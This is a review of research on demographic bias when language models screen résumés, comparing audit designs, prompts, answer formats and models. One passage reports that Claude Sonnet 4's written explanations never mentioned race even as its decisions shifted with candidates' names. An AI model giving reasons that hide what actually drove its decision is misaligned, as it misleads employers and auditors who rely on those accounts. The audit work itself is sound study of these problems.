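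The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the hints were explicit, but when the hints were faint, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. Removing names and languages from a résumé therefore does not hide an applicant's background if community work and hobbies remain. However, recognizing the background did not lead the models to give noticeably lower scores.

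The forced choices in this study could easily have led an auditor to a different conclusion. They produced the misleading selection ratio of 0.39 and made ethnic hints look harmful in another way. Against a résumé with no closing section, models chose the one with a neutral section 64.8% of the time, but chose ones with ethnic hints only 58.8% to 63.4% of the time. Chen and Xiao's explanation that models prefer fuller content accounts for why any closing section helped, but not why the neutral one helped most. A simple preference for the majority group doesn't explain it either, because the Anglo version also did worse than the neutral one.

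### What a null result with names shows

If an audit finds a gap close to zero with a narrow interval, swapping the names it tested made little difference in that task. This result is useful to an employer whose software reads names on résumés. For example, the equivalence tests by Vohra and Ravikiran are good evidence against a sizeable ranking penalty for the Black names they used, but they don't show whether an application written in African American English would be penalized.

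A null result is more convincing if the model can usually guess each applicant's race from the name, but it still covers only names. An applicant's dialect, college or hobbies could affect the decision, whether or not the model connects them to race.

Name swaps also leave out most of the people an auditor is concerned about. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that was more common among Black families than White families. Many of the rest had names such as Joshua or Ashley, and swapping names can't measure bias they face because of something else in their application.

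## What realistic hiring detail does to audit results

An employer's screening prompt is likely to include details beyond the résumé and the request for a decision, such as the company's name, its culture and how few applicants can advance. Most audits leave these details out, and adding them can produce a gap between identity groups in a model that looked fair without them.

### Adding a company to the prompt

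Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from two earlier audits in which short instructions against bias had worked well. They took about 110 résumés for IT jobs from the collection that Veldanda et al. had used, and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The prompt told the model to screen candidates and to answer only yes or no on whether to interview them. It always included one of four anti-bias instructions:

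- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, not to discriminate either for or against disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as requirements that the job doesn't really need
- a long statement on fair hiring, which rejects favouring anyone because of race

The realistic version kept these instructions and added a company. For Meta, it said that the company was hiring for mid-level IT roles in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, and included a long description of its culture from its careers page. This was enough to produce a gap in favour of Black candidates in most of the seven models:

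| Model | Candidates accepted: simple / Meta | Gap favouring Black candidates: simple / Meta | Ratio of the odds, Black to White: simple / Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% / 40% | 1.9 pp / 11.6 pp | 1.2 / 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% / 53% | −0.7 pp / 10.3 pp | 0.9 / 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% / 68% | 1.1 pp / 8.9 pp | 1.1 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% / 49% | 0.5 pp / 8.4 pp | 1.0 / 1.4 |
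| GPT-4o | 75% / 59% | 1.1 pp / 6.6 pp | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% / 83% | 0.5 pp / 3.8 pp | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% / 80% | 0.5 pp / 2.1 pp | 1.1 / 1.1 |

These figures are averages over the four instructions. Women also did better than men, usually by a smaller margin. With the Meta text, they led by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points in the three commercial models, although GPT-4o had already favoured women by 3.8 points with the simple prompt.

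Lower acceptance rates caused part of the increase in the gap, but they were not the main cause. With the simple prompt, Mistral's odds of accepting a Black candidate were 1.2 times its odds of accepting a White one. If that ratio had stayed the same, the drop in acceptances would have widened the gap to only about 4 points, but it reached 11.6. Gemma 2 27B is the exception. Its ratio barely changed, so its gap widened mostly because it accepted fewer candidates.

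No instruction was reliably the best. With Mistral, the warning from Tamkin and colleagues left a racial gap of 4.1 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15. With Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 10.8 points, nearly the largest of the four. An employer who tested instructions on one model could easily choose one that works poorly on another.

### Reasoning and selectivity

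Karvonen and Marks also had commercial models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, which appeared to remove the racial gap. The gap came back when they also told the models that more than 200 people had applied, that only 10 could have interviews, and that only candidates in roughly the top 10% of IT professionals should pass.

| Model | Meta text, yes or no only | Meta text, reasoning first | Meta text, reasoning first, "top 10%" rule |
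|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 pp (49% accepted) | 0.1 pp (87%) | 7.4 pp (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 pp (59%) | 3.8 pp (80%) | 4.6 pp (20%) |
| Claude | 8.9 pp (68%), Sonnet 4 | 2.4 pp (84%), 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8 pp (62%), 3.5 Sonnet |

All of these gaps favour Black candidates except Gemini's 0.1, which is too small to be meaningful. Karvonen and Marks conclude that parts of a prompt interact unpredictably, and Gemini's results support this. Without reasoning, its odds of accepting a Black candidate were 1.4 times its odds of accepting a White candidate. The odds were about equal with reasoning, and 1.3 times as high for Black candidates once the rule was added.

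GPT-4o's gap shrank mainly because reasoning made it accept more candidates, as in the earlier example of the shop's cut-off. Its odds of accepting Black candidates were about 1.3 times its odds of accepting White candidates in all three settings, so neither the reasoning nor the rule changed how it responded to race.

The Claude figures are harder to compare because they come from two models. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the "top 10%" rule, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, including for both reasoning results in the table. Only the rise from 2.4 to 7.8 points is a change within the same model.

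The models accepted between 20% and 62% of candidates, so none of them applied the rule literally. They could not compare candidates with other applicants because each request contained a single résumé. The rule made the models stricter, but it did not reproduce screening by software that ranks a real pool of applicants and keeps the best tenth.

### Why the gaps favoured Black candidates and women

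Meta's culture text might have caused the gap by praising diversity. Karvonen and Marks tested this by deleting its section on accessibility and engagement, which mentioned "people from all backgrounds". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured Black and female candidates by similar amounts. That section was therefore not the main cause, but the remaining text still included related principles such as "Serve everyone" and "Promote economic opportunity". The models also favoured the same groups when the employer was General Motors or Palantir. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because General Motors lists "Be Inclusive" among its expected behaviours and Palantir's text asks for a wide range of backgrounds.

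The anti-bias instructions could also have contributed. A model warned about discrimination might overcorrect in favour of the groups it associates with discrimination. Two of the four instructions explicitly forbid this, and gaps appeared with them too, but a model can fail to follow an instruction. The instructions did not prevent the gap, but because every prompt contained one of the four, the experiment can't show whether it would have been larger or smaller without them.

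The effect also appeared without names. In another test, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added a line about membership of the alumni technology network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). With the Meta text, the four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points. A college also suggests prestige and region, so race may not explain all of this difference.

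Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations of their decisions for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one case it invited Tamika Williams to interview because her government experience was "transferable", but rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé, partly because that experience might not suit a technology company. Some of the 63 changes may be noise. But an employer who checked for discrimination by reading the explanations would have found no sign of the 10- to 11-point gap in that test.

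Karvonen and Marks shrank the gap in the open models by editing their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, treated the difference between the two averages as a direction representing race, and moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for gender. The racial gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points, including those from college names, which suggests that the college names had affected decisions at least partly by signaling race. The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It could change overall acceptance rates too, raising Gemma 3 12B's from 54% to 67% with the Meta text.

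### How realistic the added detail was

The experiment is strong evidence that a gap near zero in a simple prompt can become substantial in a longer one, but weaker evidence about which details matter, because Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, the locations and the culture text at the same time. They also did not test a prompt with the same amount of irrelevant text, so length alone could have made a difference. New context doesn't always alter a result. Gaebler and colleagues saw little change when they moved their prompts to a different school district.

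The prompts also generally lacked the detailed job description that nearly every vacancy has, and gave only a phrase such as "mid-level information technology roles". Without a list of requirements, a model has to supply its own criteria for a good candidate, which may increase the influence of a name. All the résumés were for IT jobs, and the contexts came from three large American companies. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the four instructions as independent tests although they used the same résumés.

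Real screening systems may also work in several steps. One model might summarise each application and another score the summary, so the model that makes the decision would never receive the applicant's name.

### Summaries that feed a hiring decision

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested such a pipeline in *Bias in the Tails*. (Huy Nghiem also led the study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 picked candidates and set salaries.) They built 1,073 résumés from anonymised career histories and the US Labor Department's standard descriptions of the work in each job. They matched each résumé with three real job advertisements and presented it under eight names in turn, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders.

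Four models then wrote a four-sentence summary of every version. The first three sentences had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant suited the job. The models had to refer to the applicant as "they" and leave out the name. Each model summarized every version twice, for a total of 982,656 summaries.

The names had almost no effect on the facts, the length or how positive the summaries were. The fourth sentence varied more. Nghiem and colleagues used a classifier to score its agency, meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes charge. They first measured how much the score changed when a model summarised the same résumé twice under the same name, and set a threshold that only 5% of these repeats exceeded. Then they counted how often a change of name exceeded it:

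| Model | Changes above the threshold, same name | Changes above the threshold, most affected pair of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 5.3% |

Large changes were therefore up to twice as common when the name changed, but they went in both directions about equally often. The classifier may also exaggerate these changes. In one pair of summaries for a chief executive's job, Llama credited "the ability to direct staff" to an applicant with an Asian woman's name and "staff management" to one with a Black man's name. The classifier scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that seems far too large for the wording.

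To see whether the wording mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini act as hiring managers and score applicants from 1 to 10 for their fit with the job. The judges saw either the original résumé with its name, only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summary, or the whole summary. For each résumé and job, the eight names give 28 possible pairs. If *k* of the eight versions score at least 6, the share of pairs in which one applicant passes and the other fails is

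flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

If two of the eight pass, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs have different outcomes, or 43%. The averages over 5,000 sets of eight were:

| Judge | What it saw | Sets whose scores differed by 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
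| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o-mini read the résumés directly, it scored Black and Hispanic women highest, at 5.66 on average, and White men lowest, at 5.50. When it read whole summaries instead, every group averaged between 6.95 and 6.97. The pipeline nearly removed the difference between groups, probably because the judge no longer saw a name. An audit that compared only group averages would have found nothing wrong, even though an applicant could still pass or fail depending on how the summary happened to describe them.

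It is less clear how much of this instability comes from the names. The flip rates compare different names, with no matching rate for repeated summaries under one name. For the fourth sentence itself, 72% to 88% of the cases in which a name produced an unusually large change were also unstable when the name stayed the same. Much of the variation in the judges' scores is therefore likely to be noise that would affect anyone. Nghiem and colleagues conclude from this overlap that an employer could find most of the fragile cases by generating each summary twice and having a person review those where the two versions disagree.

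The largest flip rates also come from discarding the facts and judging an applicant on one sentence, which few employers would do. With whole summaries, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent than with résumés, and Gemma was slightly less. The judges were small language models and no recruiters took part, so the simulation doesn't show how a human reader would respond to the same differences in wording.

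### Screening against a full job description

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, included the detailed job requirements that most of the prompts about Meta lacked. They adapted 14 job descriptions from Indian employers and official sources, covering IT, law, medicine, hospital management and education. For each job they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made 14 variations by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. This produced 210 résumés with known differences in quality. People who worked in these fields compared some pairs of résumés and agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time.

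The known differences let Roy and colleagues check whether a screening system notices things that it ought to notice. They tested four open-weight models in six answer formats, with 20 repeats. After they removed three required qualifications, scores from 0 to 100 fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs in every model. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive:

| Model | Jobs with a lower score | Jobs with fewer "yes" answers |
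|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

When the three required qualifications were removed, MiniMax lowered a backend software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the applicant every time. If a model's answers in a given format barely change when an applicant loses three required qualifications, finding no gap between names in that format is weak evidence of equal treatment. Removing qualifications tests both whether the model's answers can show a gap and whether the auditor's analysis can find it, while planted disparities test only the analysis.

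Scores also aren't comparable between models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "yes" and "no" decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek. An employer who switched from one to the other and kept the same cut-off would therefore change which candidates get through.

In direct comparisons, all four models favoured the résumé that appeared second, the opposite of what Rozado found in other models. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger applicant less than half the time when that applicant's résumé appeared first.

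Roy and colleagues then tested names by having models score résumés. Each résumé appeared under 80 Indian names, some with surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection in India. Scores did not differ significantly between these names and the others, but individual scores could differ sharply. GPT-OSS gave one weakened IT résumé 55 under Pooja Nadar, which has a protected surname, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. However, Roy and colleagues chose such pairs afterwards from a very large number of scores, and Nemotron produced a similar difference in the opposite direction.

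The paper also compares results for 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS showed no significant differences, while Nemotron showed 29 after correction for the number of comparisons. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports little or no bias in any of the models, which is a fair summary for the other three but not for Nemotron.

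The two studies don't show whether a full job description prevents the gaps that appeared with the Meta text, because they differ in many other ways, including the models, the countries, the answer format and the presence of a company description. A direct test would add a full list of requirements to the Meta prompt and leave everything else the same.

### Records from a hiring tool in use

The applicants in an audit are invented, however much detail the auditor adds. Records from a working hiring system show what happened to real applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (May 2026) described a study of about 4 million job applications screened by one company's software. The underlying paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), shows that the software was not a language model and did not read résumés.

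The company, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

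Bommasani and colleagues divided each group's recommendation rate by that of the group with the highest rate. They counted an adverse impact where this ratio fell below the regulators' threshold of 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which is above the threshold.

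Separate results for each position looked worse. The software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and these popular positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If these positions had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced. (Stanford HAI gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%.)

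An identity-swap audit that averages over many occupations can hide opposite gaps in different jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each of two jobs. The software recommends 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30% of Black and 50% of White applicants for the finance job. Each group's overall rate is 50%, although Black applicants for the finance job do much worse than White applicants.

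The records also track the same people across employers, which swapping names on separate résumés cannot do. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and among those who applied for ten, the figure was still 4%. Both rates are higher than they would be if the decisions for each position were independent. In the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, where employers used a variety of screening methods, the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that relying on one supplier causes the difference, though the jobs and applicants in the two studies were also quite different.

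A name-swap audit would have missed the racial disparities because the models received only data on how people played the games, so changing a name would not have affected the results. But the records can't show why the groups' results differed. They contain no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so, unlike in an identity-swap audit, some of the difference could reflect abilities that an employer has good reason to want.

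About 60% of applicants in the records did not report their race, and nobody knows exactly how each employer used the recommendations. The records also end before language models became common in hiring. They are good evidence that a tool in real use can disadvantage a group in particular jobs while passing a pooled test, but they don't measure how often language models that screen résumés do the same.

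## Why résumé-screening studies disagree about who is favoured

Studies of résumé screening have found models favouring White men, models favouring women and Black applicants, and models favouring no group. Some of these results seem to conflict only because the studies measured different things, but others really do conflict, including several from audits of the same model.

### What the main studies found

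Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, found no detectable gap by race or gender when models sorted résumés into job categories. They took 334 résumés in IT, teaching and construction and put each one under four names, suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude for a yes-or-no answer on whether each résumé suited a given category.

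*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a small advantage for White names in GPT-3.5. The study used one résumé for each of ten occupations, put each under 32 names, and had the model score every version 50 times with each of three prompts, for a total of 48,000 scores. When the prompt simply asked for a rating from 1 to 100, White names scored 0.91 points higher than Black names, 1.14 higher than Asian names and 0.75 higher than Hispanic names. The other two prompts, which asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the person, produced no significant differences by race.

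In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan describe their 2024 study, which has the most dramatic headline figure. They put 554 résumés under names associated with Black or White men or women. They then used three text-embedding models, which measure how similar two texts are, to pick the résumés closest to each of 571 job descriptions. White names did better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%.

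Other studies have found the opposite. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), models slightly favoured women and non-White applicants for teaching posts. Its *Supplemental Material*, which covers eleven models, converts the models' ratings into hiring decisions. Hiring rates differed between groups by a few percentage points, and the gap was largest when only candidates with the top rating were hired.

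In an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave women an advantage of about 0.45 points out of 100. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the team reports that leading models overall favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

Gao and colleagues found gaps in both directions in one audit. GPT-3.5 advanced White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, while thirteen later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points.

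Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models in Japanese. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*, and put each under twelve male and twelve female names. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models scored the résumés 0.162 points higher under female names than under male names (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203).

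| Study | System | Identity signal | Task | Answer format | Measure | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude | Name, pronouns, email address | Match a résumé to a job category | Yes or no | Gap in correct "yes" answers | None detected |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Full name | Assess a résumé for a job | Score from 1 to 100 | Difference in average score | White names, with one prompt of three |
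| Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 | Three embedding models | First name | Find the résumés closest to a job description | Similarity, top 10% selected | Share of tests with a significant difference | White and male names |
| Gaebler and colleagues, 2024 | Eight chat models, later eleven | Name, pronouns, title | Assess an applicant for a teaching post | Rating from 1 to 5 | Difference in standard deviations | Women and minority applicants |
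| An, Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Five chat models | Name | Assess a résumé for an entry-level job | Score from 0 to 100 | Difference in average score | Women, while Black men did worst |
| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | Fourteen chat models | Full name | Decide on a phone interview | Yes or no | Gap in percentage points | White and male names in GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or neither, in later models |
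| Hoffstedde and colleagues, 2026 | Five chat models | First name | Assess a résumé for one of four roles | Score from 1 to 10 | Difference in average score | Women |

From best to worst supported, the possible explanations for the conflicts are:

1. The studies measured different things, and some could not detect small gaps.
2. Models differ from one another.
3. The tasks, answer formats and surrounding details differed.
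4. Wilson and Caliskan tested a different kind of system.
5. The studies covered different jobs.
6. Older models favour White and male names, and newer ones do not.
7. The prompts made the same request in different words.

### Different measures

The 85.1% figure is the share of tests that favoured White names, not a gap in selection rates. For each of three models and nine occupations, Wilson and Caliskan selected the top 10% of résumés for every job description and tested whether one group appeared significantly more often. That made 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. Any statistically significant difference in favour of White names counts as a preference, however small.

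Suppose each test includes 10,000 résumés with White names and 10,000 with Black names, and the system selects 2,000 of them. With no preference, about 1,000 from each group would get through. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual numbers depart from that:

χ² = (White selected − 1,000)² / 1,000 + (Black selected − 1,000)² / 1,000

A value above 3.84 counts as significant. Here are two invented audits in which 23 of the 27 tests come out as shown and the other four find no difference:

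| | Selected, White / Black | Selection rates | Gap | χ² | Tests favouring White names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 1,050 / 950 | 10.5% / 9.5% | 1 pp | 5 | 85% |
| Second audit | 1,500 / 500 | 15% / 5% | 10 pp | 500 | 85% |

Both audits could truthfully report that the system preferred White names in 85% of tests, even though the gap in one is ten times the gap in the other. If the groups are equally large and only 10% of résumés get through, the largest possible gap is 20 points, with 20% of one group selected and none of the other, so a gap of 85 points would be impossible.

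Male names were ahead in 14 of the 27 gender tests and female names in 3, while the other 10 showed no significant difference. The percentages for race do not convert to whole numbers out of 27, so they probably come from a different number of comparisons. The tests are also not independent, since they reuse the same names and all three models derive from Mistral 7B.

The audit by Gao and colleagues would show a preference for Black names in 64% of tests if counted the same way, because nine of the fourteen models significantly favoured them. Those nine gaps ranged from 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points.

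Standardised effects can also make similar results look different. Hoffstedde and colleagues report an effect of 0.219 for women, while Rozado found 0.09 standard deviations when models scored CVs one at a time. Hoffstedde and colleagues divided the average difference by the spread of the differences between paired scores, which is small because both scores are for the same résumé. It is more usual to divide by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, which was roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points within each model. That gives an effect of about 0.1, close to Rozado's.

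A study may find no gap only because it was too small. Veldanda and colleagues had about 110 résumés per job category, which gave them about 220 versions for each race. If a model answered yes for 90% of the White versions, a gap would have had to be about 7 percentage points to be statistically significant. They also set a threshold of 15% of the higher group's rate, which would be 13.5 points here. A gap of the size Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 would have been a difference of about five résumés. Even if all five had favoured White names, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

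In the paper's appendix, Claude 2 had racial gaps of 3.1 to 4.1 points. These were larger than GPT-3.5's gap in the later audit, but none was statistically significant. The method could detect large effects, since a note saying that the applicant was pregnant changed Claude 2's rate of correct "yes" answers by 11 to 26 points. The results are therefore decent evidence against large effects of race or gender in that task, but they provide little evidence about effects of 2 or 3 points.

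Later papers have made the disagreement look worse by misdescribing this experiment. Every résumé appeared under all four names, yet Gao and colleagues object that differences in education and experience between the résumés make it hard to isolate the effect of race. Gaebler and colleagues list the experiment among studies that found disparities opposite to their own, although it found none.

Labelling a whole study with one favoured group also makes studies appear to conflict when their data don't. Lukk's table of earlier audits lists the study by Armstrong and colleagues as finding that models favour advantaged groups, although two of its three prompts showed no significant racial difference. The table gives the same label to the study by An, Acquaye and colleagues, in which models favoured White applicants in many settings but generally accepted women more often than men when the prompt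 did not mention qualifications.

### Differences between models

Different measures can't explain why models disagree within a single audit. Gao and colleagues gave all fourteen models the same 24,024 pairs and the same prompt, so the contrast between GPT-3.5 and the others must come from the models or their settings. These six models show how much they varied:

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
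|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White names ahead by 2.12 pp | Men ahead by 1.92 pp |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women ahead by 5.80 pp |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names ahead by 1.04 pp | Women ahead by 2.12 pp |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black names ahead by 0.67 pp | Women ahead by 0.18 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names ahead by 0.37 pp | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

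Models also differed in how often a name changed the decision. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave different answers to the two versions in 15% of pairs, compared with 2% for Gemma 4 31B. About 60% of Llama's changes favoured Black names and 40% favoured White ones. Because these partly cancelled out, the 3.01-point gap understates how often its decisions changed.

This is strong evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't establish a lasting ranking of models by bias. Gao and colleagues tested all the models with a single prompt, which gave a job title, company, location and date but no description of the work. They also switched off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so the null result for GPT-5.4 mini may not hold when the model reasons before it answers.

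### Different tasks and surrounding details

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation either, because studies of GPT-3.5 alone disagree:

| Study | Version | Answer format | Result by race or origin | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | 2023, no date stamp | Yes or no | None detected | None detected |
| Lippens | June 2023 | Score, with prompts in Dutch | Dutch names ahead | No overall gap |
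| Armstrong and colleagues | November 2023 | Score from 1 to 100 | White names ahead with one prompt | No significant gap |
| Gaebler and colleagues | January 2024 | Rating from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants ahead | Women ahead |
| An, Huang and colleagues | No version given | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men behind White men | Women ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | May 2023 | Yes or no | White names ahead | Men ahead |

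OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so differences between versions could explain some of these conflicts, but not all. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose White women most often but offered women lower salaries when given a biography. Armstrong and colleagues found that the same version of GPT-3.5 that scored men's and women's résumés almost equally gave women about 16 fewer months of work experience when it wrote résumés from a name alone.

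Newer models show similar conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no gender gap in the yes-or-no decisions that Gao and colleagues collected, but clearly favoured women when it scored Japanese résumés in another study. Llama 3.3 70B significantly favoured women in the yes-or-no decisions but not in the Japanese scores. Ranking the two models by gender bias would therefore give opposite orders in the two studies. The answer format may have contributed, because a score can show a preference too slight to change a yes-or-no decision. That explanation fits Gemini but not Llama, and the two studies also used different languages, jobs and résumés.

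The best evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of the task and kept the model the same. Adding a company description was enough to produce a gap in favour of Black candidates in most of the models that Karvonen and Marks tested. The evidence on answer format is weaker. Lukk found that ratings and rankings favoured opposite groups, but this was for Asian people asking for aid, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal between Black and White job applicants. The evidence therefore supports surrounding detail more strongly than answer format as an explanation for racial gaps in hiring, although most of the conflicting studies differed in both.

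### A different kind of system

Wilson and Caliskan's models did not judge anyone's suitability. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system compared the vector for a résumé, *r*, with the vector for a job description, *j*:

similarity = (r · j) / (|r| |j|)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Wilson and Caliskan placed the name at the start of each résumé, so changing the name shifted the vector slightly and could move the résumé into or out of the top 10%. The process does not assess an applicant's merits, and an instruction to treat people fairly would not work as it might in a chat model.

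Name frequency may explain part of the racial result. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text. An embedding model may represent a common name differently from a rare one, whatever race it suggests. The design is realistic, since employers see more White names, but it mixes the effect of race with that of rarity.

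The rarity of names can't explain all of the results. Names for Black men and Black women were about equally common, yet the systems favoured Black women in two-thirds of the tests that compared the two groups and Black men in 14.8%. White men did better than Black men in every test, but the names used for these two groups differed in rarity as well as race.

This study plausibly found White names ahead, when so many audits of recent chat models did not, because it tested a different kind of system. Nobody has shown this directly, because these studies did not run both kinds of system on the same résumés and names. Employers might also use both, with retrieval cutting thousands of résumés to a shortlist that a chat model then assesses. For example, if retrieval passed 105 of 1,000 White applicants and 95 of 1,000 Black applicants, and the chat model then accepted 50% of those White applicants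 and 52% of those Black applicants, about 53 White and 49 Black applicants would get through. An audit of the chat model alone would show an advantage for Black applicants, even though fewer of them got through overall.

### Different jobs

A model may favour women for some jobs and men for others, in which case the average result depends on which jobs the auditor includes. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found this pattern using 332,044 real job advertisements. They asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but women did better in occupations associated with women.

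Armstrong and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale. Women scored higher than men only when the prompt asked about hiring and most workers in the occupation were women. White names tended to do better in occupations with a larger share of White workers. But the study used only one résumé per occupation, so a quirk of that résumé could look like an effect of the job, and repeating each request 50 times does not fix this.

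The Japanese results count against stereotypes as a general explanation. Women did better in all four roles, and their advantage was about as large for doctors and finance managers as for secretaries and nurses. It was smallest for nurses. Wilson and Caliskan likewise found that the disparities did not necessarily follow the make-up of each occupation.

The choice of job could still have affected Gaebler and colleagues' results. Their audit covered only teaching, and women made up 67% of the real applicants. A model that associates teaching with women might favour them for teaching jobs but not for engineering jobs, and the Texas data can't be used to test this.

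### Older and newer models

Gao and colleagues found that no model after GPT-3.5 significantly favoured White names or men, and they conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap.

Only one of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023, so anything unusual about it, or about how it responds to this prompt, would look like a difference between generations. Meta's older model, Llama 3.1 8B, strongly favoured Black names, and its newer one, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no clear racial gap. But the newer model is also almost nine times as large, so age may not explain the difference.

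Other studies contain models that don't fit the pattern. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured women and people of other races over White men in the decisions that Tamkin and colleagues tested. The models in Gaebler and colleagues' first audit, which included Claude 2 and Claude Instant, also rated women higher. Llama 3 70B came out later, in 2024, but gave better outcomes to White and male names in the advice that Salinas and colleagues collected, and offered women lower salaries in the tests by Nghiem and colleagues. These tasks differ from a yes-or-no screening decision, so the results don't refute a reversal in that task, but they do show that a model's release date is a poor guide to whom it will favour in general.

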